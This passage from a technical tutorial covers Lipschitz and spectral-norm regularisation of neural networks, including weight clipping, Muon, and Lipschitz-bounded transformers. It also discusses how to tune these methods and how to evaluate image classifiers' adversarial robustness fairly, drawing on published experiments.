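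This turns ordinary weight decay into a hard limit. A decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, and the update then adds at most $\eta$ to their norm. The norm can't grow beyond the value $w$ at which the two effects cancel:

$$w=w\,(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac1\lambda .$$

For the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ with $\lambda=1$ and no gradient averaging, the first singular value settles at 1 and the second stays within $1.5\,\eta$ of 0.5. If the learning rate $\eta$ decreases, weight decay under Muon therefore approaches the same solution as clipping, without a decomposition.

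In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) designed a faster substitute for clipping, for use with Muon. Their "spectral soft cap" applies two polynomials in turn to the weight matrix, changing each singular value $x$ to $y=x-ax^3$ and then to $y+ay^3$. This shrinks large values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. The strength $a$ is set from the learning rate so that the cap cancels the most that one Muon step can add to a value at the limit. With a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, $a\approx0.058$. The cap then lowers 1.01 to 1 and 0.5 by only 0.0003, whereas rescaling would lower 0.5 by 0.005.

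One study compared seven ways of controlling the weights of a three-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Muon. Dividing by the spectral norm, the soft cap and a closer approximation to clipping all came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with weight decay, with lower Lipschitz bounds. The other methods came within four points. Resetting only the largest singular value at each step did not keep the norm below its target, because a Muon update can raise many singular values at once.

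The choice of optimiser also mattered. Over 2,400 training runs on images and on Shakespeare's text, weight decay and spectral normalisation reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW, a common version of Adam. In one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, both about 45% accurate, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,619 with AdamW and weight decay. These bounds measure vectors by their root-mean-square size instead of their Euclidean length, so they are not directly comparable with those in earlier sections.

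Transformers need further changes, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by $d$, the length of the vectors being compared, instead of $\sqrt d$. With this scaling, attention has a bounded constant as long as its inputs are bounded. They also replaced each skip connection by an average that gives the block a weight of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of such connections. If a block's constant is $L_{\text{block}}$, the connection multiplies the bound by

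$$1-\frac1N+\frac{L_{\text{block}}}N,$$

which is 1 when $L_{\text{block}}=1$.

A small model with about 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text, with a Lipschitz bound below 2. For a model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, the results were:

| Limit on each layer's norm | Method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
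| 1 | spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 8 | spectral normalisation | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 16 | spectral normalisation | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none | standard model for comparison | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model with a useful bound lost almost half the accuracy. The model that matched the standard one needed four times as much text, and its bound of $10^{264}$ is far too large to certify anything. The averaging no longer keeps the bound small once the layer norms exceed 1. A block containing two matrices of norm 16 can have a constant of 256, so with 24 connections, each would multiply the bound by 11.6, and together they would multiply it by about $4\times10^{25}$. Attention raises the bound further because its constant grows with the size of its inputs.

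The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the $10^{264}$ bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. However, the batch was ordinary text, so we can't tell from it how the model would respond to a worst-case input.

The clearer benefit was stability, since the modified model diverged without limits on its weights and trained normally with them. MuonClip, which Moonshot AI developed to train a trillion-parameter model, similarly limits the weights that produce the attention scores, to stop those scores from exploding. Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz constraints on transformers are currently better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

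### What each method guarantees

The loss $\tfrac12\|W-\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)\|_F^2$ with a desired spectral norm of at most 1 allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Norm during training | Norm at the end | Solution | Main extra work per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm penalty | no limit | depends on $\lambda$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2-\lambda,\,0.5)$ for $\lambda<1.5$ | power iteration, or a decomposition for proximal steps |
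| Parseval update | no limit | near 1 if $\beta$ is large enough | between the target and the identity | two matrix products |
| Rescaling | at most 1 after each correction | at most 1 | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.25)$ | power iteration |
| Clipping | at most 1 after each correction | at most 1 | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$ | singular value decomposition |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 1 | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$ | power iteration |
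| Orthogonal parametrisation | 1 | 1 | identity | matrix inverse or series |
| Muon with weight decay of 1 | at most 1, if it starts there | at most 1 | close to $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$ | several matrix products |

The limits for rescaling and spectral normalisation hold only up to the error of power iteration. The limit for Muon holds only if the spectral norm of every update is at most the learning rate.

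In this example, a penalty reaches the limit only with $\lambda=1$, and in a real network nobody knows the right value in advance. If the aim is only to keep each layer's norm below a chosen number, clipping or spectral normalisation does that directly, and a non-smooth penalty is not worth using. A penalty makes more sense when no particular limit is known, because training can then give a layer a larger norm where that lowers the data loss enough. It can also favour structure that a norm limit does not require, such as making some pairs of columns exactly perpendicular while others stay aligned.

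## Setting the strength of the penalty and reading the training run

Because nobody knows the right $\lambda$ for a penalty in advance, one has to find it by experiment.

### Choosing $\lambda$

A workable procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network without the penalty. Record each layer's operator norm, the accuracy on held-out data, and either the certified radii or the accuracy under attack.
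2. Train again with values of $\lambda$ a factor of ten apart, keeping the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule fixed. Then try values in between, around the best ones.
3. Discard any $\lambda$ that another value beats on both clean accuracy and robustness. Choose among the rest according to how much clean accuracy you can afford to lose, and decide that before the sweep.

The norms from the first step can be used to choose a range for $\lambda$. Suppose ten layers each have a spectral norm of 4. Half the sum of the squared norms is 80, so $\lambda=0.01$ adds 0.8 to the loss. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so this penalty is noticeable but doesn't dominate the loss. With $\lambda=1$ it would add 80, and with $\lambda=10^{-5}$ only 0.0008. A sweep from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$ is a reasonable start.

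Yoshida and Miyato chose a spectral penalty strength of 0.01 by grid search, looking for a value that worked reasonably well for every network and batch size, so it may not be the best for any one of them. Their weight decay used $\lambda=10^{-4}$, but the two numbers are not comparable because weight decay shrinks all singular values, while the spectral penalty shrinks only the largest.

The learning rate and batch size also affect how quickly the penalty lowers the norms. For CIFAR-100, Yoshida and Miyato started with a learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 64 images and 1.0 for batches of 4,096. One pass through 50,000 images takes about 781 steps with the small batches and 12 with the large ones, so the learning rates summed over the pass are about 78 and 12. The same $\lambda$ therefore lowers the norms more than six times as fast per pass with small batches. The data loss also acts faster,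 so it and the penalty still balance at the same norms, but a short run with large batches may end before the norms reach that point.

Gouk and colleagues use $\lambda$ for a hard limit on each layer's norm, not for the strength of a penalty. For networks with two hidden layers on tabular data, they tried limits from 2 to 20 for the spectral and row-sum norms, and from 5 to 50 for the column-sum norm. These networks have three weight matrices, so a limit of 2 allows the product of the layer norms to reach 8, and a limit of 20 allows it to reach 8,000.

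They chose the limit by held-out accuracy, which is a poor measure of robustness. For a 19-layer image classifier they used a spectral limit of 4, which allows the product of the layers' spectral norms to reach $4^{19}$, or about $3\times10^{11}$, a bound so large that it certifies almost no robustness.

### When the penalty falls but robustness does not improve

Training can lower a norm penalty without making the network any harder to fool, most simply by moving scale from one layer to another. If two layers with a ReLU between them have norms 4 and 1, halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the second layer's weights makes both norms 2. The network still computes the same function, because ReLU satisfies $\max(0,cx)=c\max(0,x)$ for positive $c$. The sum of squared norms drops from 17 to 8, while the product of the norms stays at 4.

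For $K$ layers whose norms have product $P$, the sum of squared norms has a minimum of $K P^{2/K}$, reached when all the norms are equal. The difference between the actual sum and this minimum is how much of the penalty training could still remove by rescaling the layers with $P$ fixed. Once the difference is small, the penalty can fall much further only if $P$ falls.

Rescaling hidden units separately can lower even the product without changing the function. The example network from the beginning, with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and $W_2=[1\;\;1]$, has a layer product of 2.83. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weight by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 gives $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,2)$ and $W_2=[1\;\;0.25]$. The product is now 2.06, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant. The certified radius grows by 37%, but an attacker needs the same perturbation as before.

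Batch normalisation creates a second loophole. During training it subtracts each feature's mean over the batch, divides by the standard deviation $s_i$, and multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_i$. Halving the weights of the layer before it also halves $s_i$, so the output stays the same, apart from a small difference caused by the constant that implementations add to the variance. The penalty on those weights can therefore fall almost to zero without changing the network's function.

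The shrinking weights do affect training. Halving the weights doubles the gradient of the data loss, so a step at the same learning rate is four times as large relative to the weights. Gouk and colleagues cite van Laarhoven's earlier finding that weight decay combined with batch normalisation has no regularising effect and only changes the effective learning rate.

The bound has to include the normalisation layer's own factor, which is

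$$\max_i\left|\frac{\gamma_i}{s_i}\right| .$$

Gouk and colleagues also limit this factor, using a running average of the variance because single batches give noisy estimates. Leaving the factor unconstrained can undo the regularisation. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) reports that clipping a convolution's norm harder leads to a larger norm in the following batch normalisation layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a convolution clipped to 1, the two layers together still had a norm much larger than 1.

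Multiplying the two norms gives a valid but often loose bound. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that clipping the two layers separately controls only this product. If the weights are $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and the normalisation factors are 0.5 and 2, the product of the norms is 4, yet together the layers leave every input unchanged. Multiplying each row of the weight matrix by its factor $\gamma_i/s_i$ and computing the norm of the result gives a tighter bound. This works only where the normalisation follows the linear layer with no activation or skip connection in between.

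A third way to lower the penalty is to scale down the last layer. Halving its weights and biases halves both the margin and the Lipschitz bound, so the certified radius stays the same. Scaling down raises the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified images, because smaller margins mean less confident predictions, but when $\lambda$ is large the fall in the penalty can outweigh the rise in the loss.

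### Skip connections and pooling in the bound

A block that adds its input $x$ to the output of a branch, $B(x)$, multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 1 plus the branch's constant. If each branch has two layers of norm 0.5, this factor is 1.25, and twenty blocks multiply the bound by about 87. If the layers have norm 1, the factor is 2, and twenty blocks multiply the bound by about a million.

A penalty can lower the block's factor to 1 at best, when the branch disappears. The true constant can be smaller, because the branch may partly cancel its input. If $B(x)=-x/2$, the block halves every perturbation, but the formula gives 1.5. Some blocks apply a convolution on the skip path to change the image size, and the norm of that convolution replaces the 1.

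DenseNet, which Yoshida and Miyato used, concatenates new features with the old ones instead of adding them. The concatenation rule in the review by Luo and colleagues gives a layer with constant $b$ a factor of $\sqrt{1+b^2}$. For $b=1$ this is 1.41, compared with 2 for addition, so twenty layers give a factor of 1,024.

Gouk and colleagues assign max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, a factor of 1. This factor is correct for Euclidean length only if the windows do not overlap. With 3-by-3 windows two pixels apart, one pixel can be the maximum in four windows at once, so a change to it appears in four outputs and doubles in length.

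### What to log

To detect these problems, which the loss and the penalty alone can't reveal, one can compute the quantities below every few hundred steps, always with the weights that the finished network would use.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest singular values of each layer | they meet, then take turns being larger | a tie | lower the learning rate or use proximal steps |
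| Running norm estimate and a fully converged one | the running estimate is lower | a stale power-iteration vector | more rounds per step |
| Size of each proximal move | zero in every round | the penalised weights have become zero | reduce $\lambda$ |
| Layer product, with normalisation and skip factors | it stays flat while the penalty falls | rescaling between layers, or normalisation | penalise the logarithm of the product |
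| Margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the bound, on held-out data | it stays flat while the product falls | margins are shrinking too | compare other values of $\lambda$ by this ratio |
| All norms and the training loss | norms near zero, loss stuck at its starting value | collapse | reduce $\lambda$ or introduce it later |

It is best to record the layer product as a sum of logarithms, whose terms also show which layers contribute most. It is also best to keep several percentiles of the margin ratio, because the average can rise when easy images gain margin while images near the decision boundary lose it. The share of images with a ratio above $\varepsilon$ is the share that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$. Misclassified images have a negative margin, so this share excludes them.

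The size of a proximal move gives an estimate of how many singular values the spectral norm penalty is holding down. Each proximal step reduces the singular values by a total of $\eta\lambda$. If the whole reduction comes from one value, the Frobenius norm of the move is $\eta\lambda$. If it comes equally from $r$ values, the norm is $\eta\lambda/\sqrt r$. For a move of norm $d$, the estimate is therefore $(\eta\lambda/d)^2$. For example, with $\eta\lambda=0.05$, a move of 0.016 means the penalty is holding down about ten values.

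The combined change from the gradient and proximal steps, divided by $\eta$, is also worth logging. In the earlier matrix problem, this change is zero at the solution, whereas the subgradient returned by the software has length 0.28. With small batches the change does not reach zero, but averaging it over many steps removes much of the noise.

### Oscillation, stale vectors and collapse

Near a tie, plain gradient steps overshoot because each one lowers only one of the tied values. Lowering the learning rate helps distinguish this oscillation from ordinary batch noise. When the learning rate falls tenfold, the gap between two tied values also shrinks about tenfold, while fluctuations around a smooth minimum shrink only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. If the gap shrinks as expected and the margin ratio is steady, the oscillation does little harm.

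Power iteration can be slow to switch when a different direction becomes the one with the largest singular value. Suppose the stored vector points along a direction with singular value 1.9, with a component of only 0.001 along another direction whose singular value has just reached 2. Each round increases the relative size of that component by 11%, so the two components become equal after 67 rounds. Until then, the penalty mostly lowers the smaller singular value.

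Gouk and colleagues saw a related error. They ran one round of power iteration per training step, and when they later ran it to convergence, they found some layers slightly above the limit of 4. One remedy is to store two perpendicular vectors per layer, multiply both by $W$, and take the singular values of the resulting two-column matrix. This gives both values for the log, and a tie between the first and second singular values no longer slows convergence, although a tie between the second and third still does.

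Collapse happens because the gradient of the data loss becomes too small to counter the penalty when all the norms are small. In a plain network with ten layers of norm $s$, the data-loss gradient at any one layer is roughly proportional to the product of the other nine norms, $s^9$. The gradient of the spectral penalty is $\lambda s$. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, the two gradients are equal in size at $s=0.56$. Below that, the penalty's gradient is larger, and the ratio between the two grows as the norms fall. The network ends up giving every input the same scores, with a loss of about 2.3 and an accuracy near 10% for ten balanced classes.

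Gouk and colleagues trained a wide residual network on images of house numbers. With Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, its accuracy was 9.09%, compared with 97.92% without the penalty. They report that training failed to converge but do not give a cause. Their wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 used batch normalisation. If the house-number network did too, the growing relative step size may explain the failure better than collapse does.

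A run with low accuracy early in training may still reach good accuracy later. On CIFAR-100, wide residual networks with a norm limit were far behind the others for the first 120 passes through the data, and caught up only after the learning rate had dropped substantially. Stopping runs early to save time during a sweep could therefore eliminate good settings.

### The optimiser changes robustness too

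A sweep over $\lambda$ can mislead if the optimiser also changes. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven image datasets with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp. Adam and RMSProp both divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. They ran each setting three times, with no weight decay and, in the main experiments, no batch normalisation. They tuned the learning rate for each method and picked the models with the best validation accuracy.

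The three methods had similar accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 90.2% for SGD, 90.7% for Adam and 90.5% for RMSProp. Under adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length 0.2, accuracy was 37.6% for SGD, 29.6% for Adam and 25.5% for RMSProp. Adding momentum to SGD raised its accuracy under these perturbations only slightly, to 38.1%.

Ma and colleagues also multiplied the layer constants to bound each network's Lipschitz constant, and averaged its accuracy over random noise and two kinds of attack:

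| Dataset | Bound: SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Average accuracy under perturbation: SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 3.83 | 8.12 | 5.11 | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 22.7 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
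| Caltech101 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

SGD had the smallest bound and the highest accuracy under perturbation on all seven datasets. Of Adam and RMSProp, the one with the smaller bound also had the higher accuracy on five datasets, but not on SVHN or Imagenette.

The bounds do not explain the size of the differences. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was 4% above SGD's, but the network trained with Adam was 10 points less accurate under perturbation. The comparison leaves out the margins, which are needed to judge robustness from a Lipschitz bound. The bounds for the five larger datasets also look low, because those networks have eight skip blocks and branches of norm 1 would already give a bound of $2^8=256$. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing the optimisers than for certifying the networks.

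Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on weight norms in linear models. For example, suppose a model has two weights, every training input has the form $(2t,\,t)$, and the correct output is $5t$. Any weights with $2w_1+w_2=5$ fit the data perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves in the direction $(2,1)$ and stops at $(2,\,1)$, which has length 2.24. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplified stand-in for Adam, moves both weights equally and stops at $(1.67,\,1.67)$, which has length 2.36. The second model is 5% more sensitive to the worst perturbation because its weights have a component perpendicular to every training input.

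High frequencies play a similar role in natural images. Ma and colleagues found that removing many of them from the training images barely affected test accuracy, but that networks trained with Adam or RMSProp were more sensitive to noise at those frequencies. This supports the explanation for deep networks but does not prove it.

Batch normalisation lowered robustness overall, though networks trained with SGD remained the most robust in most tests. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 0.2, accuracy fell to 27.9% for SGD, 16.0% for Adam and 15.2% for RMSProp. The 12-point gap between SGD and Adam could be mistaken for the effect of a regulariser, so showing that a penalty improved robustness requires a baseline trained with the same optimiser and normalisation.

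## Testing the trained network with attacks

An attack searches for adversarial perturbations within a size limit. If it finds one, the network is vulnerable at that input, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, and a weak attack can make almost any network look robust.

### What a sound test consists of

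Different attacks fail on different images, so a sound test runs several strong ones and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. If the network classifies 60% of the images correctly under each of two attacks but only 45% correctly under both, the reported accuracy should be 45%. At least one attack should use only the network's outputs, not its gradients. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune, includes one such attack.

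The test should cover a range of perturbation sizes, because one network can resist small perturbations better than another but large ones worse. It should also use more than one norm, because a real gain in the regulariser's own norm may not extend to others.

The baseline should have the same clean accuracy as the regularised network. A network with 80% accuracy on clean images and 45% under attack is not clearly better than one with 86% and 43%, because other changes to training also increase robustness while lowering clean accuracy. One can train the baseline with several settings and compare the two methods where their clean accuracies match. The optimiser and normalisation have to match too. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and differences between training runs add to this uncertainty.

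### When the attack's gradients fail

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If that gradient is zero or misleading, the attack makes no progress, and the network appears robust even though adversarial perturbations exist.

Large scores can make a gradient attack fail. Suppose the margin at an image is 10, and we multiply the last layer's weights and biases by 20. This doesn't change the network's answer to any input, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the margin is now 200, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. Norm penalties usually shrink the scores, so this failure can affect only the unregularised baseline and make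 the regulariser look worse than it is.

A one-step attack can also fail because it uses only the gradient at the original image. Adversarial training with such an attack can produce a loss that bends sharply near the training images. The gradient there then points in a useless direction, even though other perturbations of the same size fool the network. Rounding the input, adding random components and using activations with flat regions can also hide the gradient. A Lipschitz regulariser does not cause any of these effects itself, but other parts of the system may.

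Several inexpensive checks reveal such failures:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Allow larger perturbations | accuracy never rises, and falls to about zero when the limit disappears |
| Add steps and random restarts | accuracy falls, then levels off |
| Compare one step with many | many steps do at least as much damage |
| Run an attack without gradients | it does no better than the gradient attack |
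| Reuse perturbations computed on another network | they do less damage than those computed on this one |
| Add random noise of the same size | it causes no errors on images where the attack failed |
| Divide all scores by a constant | accuracy under attack stays the same |
| Compare with the certified radius | no attack succeeds inside it |

If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the bound or the code that computes it probably contains a mistake. The other unexpected results suggest a weak attack, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

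### Parseval networks and Deep Defense

The experiments below date from 2017 to 2021. Their absolute accuracies are now out of date, and the earliest experiments used attacks that would not be a sufficient test today.

Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount. They reported the attack sizes as signal-to-noise ratios, which correspond to perturbations between 0.3% and 2.2% of the image's Euclidean length. The table shows the percentage accuracy of wide residual networks at perturbation sizes of 1% and 2.2%. The "Orthogonality only" networks keep ordinary skip connections, which the full method replaces with weighted averages.

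| Network | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2.2% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 76.6 | 67.2 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| Orthogonality only | no | 78.8 | 61.4 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Full Parseval | no | 81.8 | 69.1 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Standard | yes | 86.8 | 84.9 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| Orthogonality only | yes | 87.0 | 85.2 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Full Parseval | yes | 86.9 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

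Without adversarial training, the full method was more accurate than the standard network at every perturbation size, by up to 10.8 points. On house numbers the gain was at most one point. Orthogonality alone helped against small perturbations but lowered accuracy at 2.2%, so the gain at that size depended on the averaging. With adversarial training, the full method made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 at these two sizes, and on CIFAR-100 it lost 12 points at 2.2%. In fully connected networks, Parseval training was consistently more robust than weight decay, and on CIFAR-10 it matched adversarial training.

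The choice of attack weakens all these comparisons. Cisse and colleagues aimed for robustness to Euclidean perturbations but tested only a one-step attack in the largest-coordinate norm. They also used a one-step attack for adversarial training. The accuracy of the adversarially trained standard network on CIFAR-10 fell by only two points when the perturbation more than doubled, which could mean that the attack's gradient had become misleading. A later result suggests that a one-step attack can greatly overestimate robustness. Araujo and colleagues attacked a standard network of the same architecture with 200 steps and changes of up to 0.031 per value, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0%. The largest perturbations in the Parseval test were somewhat smaller, at most 0.022 per value, but the standard network still classified 67% of the images correctly.

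*Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) compared Parseval training with a regulariser that acts on perturbations directly. For each training image, the method uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for short perturbations, to estimate the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The regulariser favours a long perturbation when the answer is right and a short one when it is wrong. The whole calculation is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train the network through it.

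Deep Defense reports the average DeepFool distance on test images, as a percentage of the image's length. It also reports accuracy under the one-step attack at two sizes. The full size was chosen so that the network trained with Deep Defense scored exactly 50%, and the other is half that size.

| Network | Distance: original, Parseval, Deep Defense | Accuracy at half size: original, Parseval | Accuracy at full size: original, Parseval |
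|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11.1, 11.1, 22.5 | 29.1, 29.0 | 3.3, 3.0 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 20.5, 20.3, 28.4 | 53.9, 66.5 | 19.8, 19.6 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.6, 3.4, 5.3 | 37.8, 50.4 | 23.9, 22.1 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 4.2, 4.3, 5.6 | 49.2, 49.8 | 33.6, 17.7 |

Parseval training again helped mainly against smaller perturbations. It gained nearly 13 points on two networks with half-size perturbations, but lost 16 points on another with full-size ones. The DeepFool distance clearly increased on only one of the four networks.

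This comparison is not entirely fair to Parseval training, because Yan and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones. On MNIST they used $\beta=0.0001$. With that value, the Parseval update takes about 3,500 steps to halve a small deviation from orthogonality, even if it acts on the whole matrix every time. They applied it to a random 30% of the columns and trained for five passes through the data, which would be 3,000 steps with batches of 100. Deep Defense also had the advantage of training on the same attack used to measure the distance. Still, it also gave much higher accuracy under the one-step attack, without losing clean accuracy.

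### The case against small norms

The main counter-evidence came in 2021, when Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, tested layer penalties with AutoAttack. Their own regulariser, norm decay, is non-smooth. It adds

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|W_i\|$$

to the loss, where the sum covers the $N$ convolutional and fully connected layers and the norm is either the largest row sum or the largest column sum of absolute values. They derived exact formulas for convolutions that account for padding and for filters that move several positions at a time.

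To soften the jumps in the gradient near ties, norm decay uses a running average of the penalty's subgradients,

$$h\leftarrow\gamma h+(1-\gamma)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the latest subgradient and $\gamma=0.5$. If two rows take turns being the largest, the average settles into giving weights of 2/3 and 1/3 to the current row and the other, instead of 1 and 0. The steps still alternate, but less violently.

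Liang and Huang trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with norm decay, weight decay or singular value clipping, each at four strengths. Against changes of 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel value, the accuracy of every network was practically zero. They therefore compared the networks at 1/255, with these accuracies in percent:

| Network | No regulariser | Row-sum penalty: strongest, best | Column-sum penalty: strongest, best | Clipping: strongest, best |
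|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.9, 60.8 | 56.5, 62.5 | 48.8, 56.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 20.0, 38.9 | 24.5, 38.3 | 35.2, 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 28.6, 37.6 | 33.6, 38.2 | 30.5, 37.4 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.2, 30.6 | 29.2, 34.3 | 27.7, 29.0 |

All four networks were less robust with any method at its strongest setting, including weight decay, than with no regulariser. Weaker settings sometimes improved robustness, by up to 6 points, and often raised clean accuracy too. But choosing the best of four settings after seeing the test results favours the regulariser, and chance may account for much of the gain. Weight decay at $10^{-5}$, fifty times weaker than the default in the Parseval experiments, raised ResNet-18's robustness by 3.9 points and lowered RegNetX's by 3.8.

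They also measured the row-sum norms of layers in networks trained with three forms of adversarial training. These networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, yet their norms were comparable or larger.

Liang and Huang explain these results by disputing two steps in the usual reasoning. First, large layer norms need not give the network a large Lipschitz constant, because the contributions of different hidden units can cancel. Second, a large Lipschitz constant need not make the network easy to fool, because the function may be steep only where there are no data. For example, suppose one class lies at $x=0$ and the other at $x=1$, and the score rises from 0 to 1 in a strip of width 0.001 around $x=0.5$. The slope there is 1,000, but no perturbation smaller than 0.499 can change an answer. More generally, they prove that when the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some neural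 network resists every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$, and that its Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large.

They suggest that penalties may do harm because a constrained network has to give up flatness near the data to keep its accuracy. To illustrate how the constraint limits accuracy, they point out that no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit $1/x$ well between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches a magnitude of 4.

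They read the Parseval table as showing that the method improves robustness only slightly in most cases and reduces it in some. The table does show reductions, but "slightly" understates the gains of 7 to 11 points on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The weak attack is a better reason to doubt those gains. They also attacked a published network whose convolutions are orthogonal by construction. Its clean accuracy was only 72.2%, and its accuracy at 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. A change of 8/255 in every input value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, which is a severe test for a network that limits only Euclidean amplification.

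### What can be said in reply

The theoretical examples show that robustness does not require small norms. They do not settle whether small norms are sufficient, but a bound that is small compared with the margins does rule out adversarial perturbations. The $1/x$ example also matters less for classification than for regression, because dividing all scores by 4 reduces the slope to 1 without changing any answer. However, the smaller margins can make training with cross-entropy harder.

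The experiments are harder to dismiss, but Liang and Huang compare only the networks' norms, which are weak evidence about robustness without the margins. An adversarially trained network with larger norms could also have larger margins.

Batch normalisation may explain part of the failure. Residual networks such as ResNet-18 normally use it, and norm decay acts only on the convolutional and fully connected weights, so training can shrink those weights without changing the function the network computes. Clipping has a similar weakness, because the normalisation between the clipped convolutions can still amplify its input. This would explain why the penalties did not help, but it does not fully explain why they did harm. The growing step size relative to the weights could have contributed to the harm.

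A mismatch of norms cannot explain the results either. Clipping targets Euclidean perturbations, but the row-sum penalty targets exactly the perturbations used in the test, and it did worst on ResNet-18, where it lowered accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 20.0%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.2% to 93.0%.

This study is better evidence than the Parseval and Deep Defense comparisons because it used a stronger attack. Layer penalties alone can help against very small perturbations, but not reliably, and in these experiments they gave almost no protection at a perturbation size of 8/255.

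### Adding norm control to adversarial training

The evidence is better for combining the two methods. Adversarially trained networks often classify attacked training images almost perfectly but do poorly on attacked test images. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, derived bounds on this gap that grow with the product of the layers' spectral norms. They therefore divided each weight matrix by $\max(1,\sigma_1/\beta)$, which limits its spectral norm to $\beta$, and chose $\beta$ using 500 validation images.

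For adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 15-step Euclidean attacks of length 2.44, the accuracies under attack, in percent, were:

| Network | Training, no limit | Test, no limit | Training, with limit | Test, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| Inception | 99 | 53 | 100 | 58 |
| ResNet | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| Two hidden layers | 93 | 35 | 66 | 48 |

The experiments covered 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, 32 of them with adversarial training. Of those 32, the limit improved test accuracy in 27 and left it the same, to the nearest percent, in the other five. It never lowered accuracy partly because $\beta$ was selected from candidates that included the option of having no limit. On MNIST, where accuracy was already high, many of the gains were small.

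The gains look large because the baselines had no other regulariser. For AlexNet, Farnia and colleagues found that accuracy on validation images under attack was 48% with no regulariser, 52% with dropout (which switches off random units during training), 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the spectral limit. Weight decay therefore gave more than half of the improvement that the spectral limit did.

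The same experiment shows that computing the correct norm matters. Accuracy was 55% when the reshaped filter matrix was normalised instead of the convolution itself. The norms of the two convolutional layers were supposed to be at most 1.6, but were actually 7.7 and 7.5.

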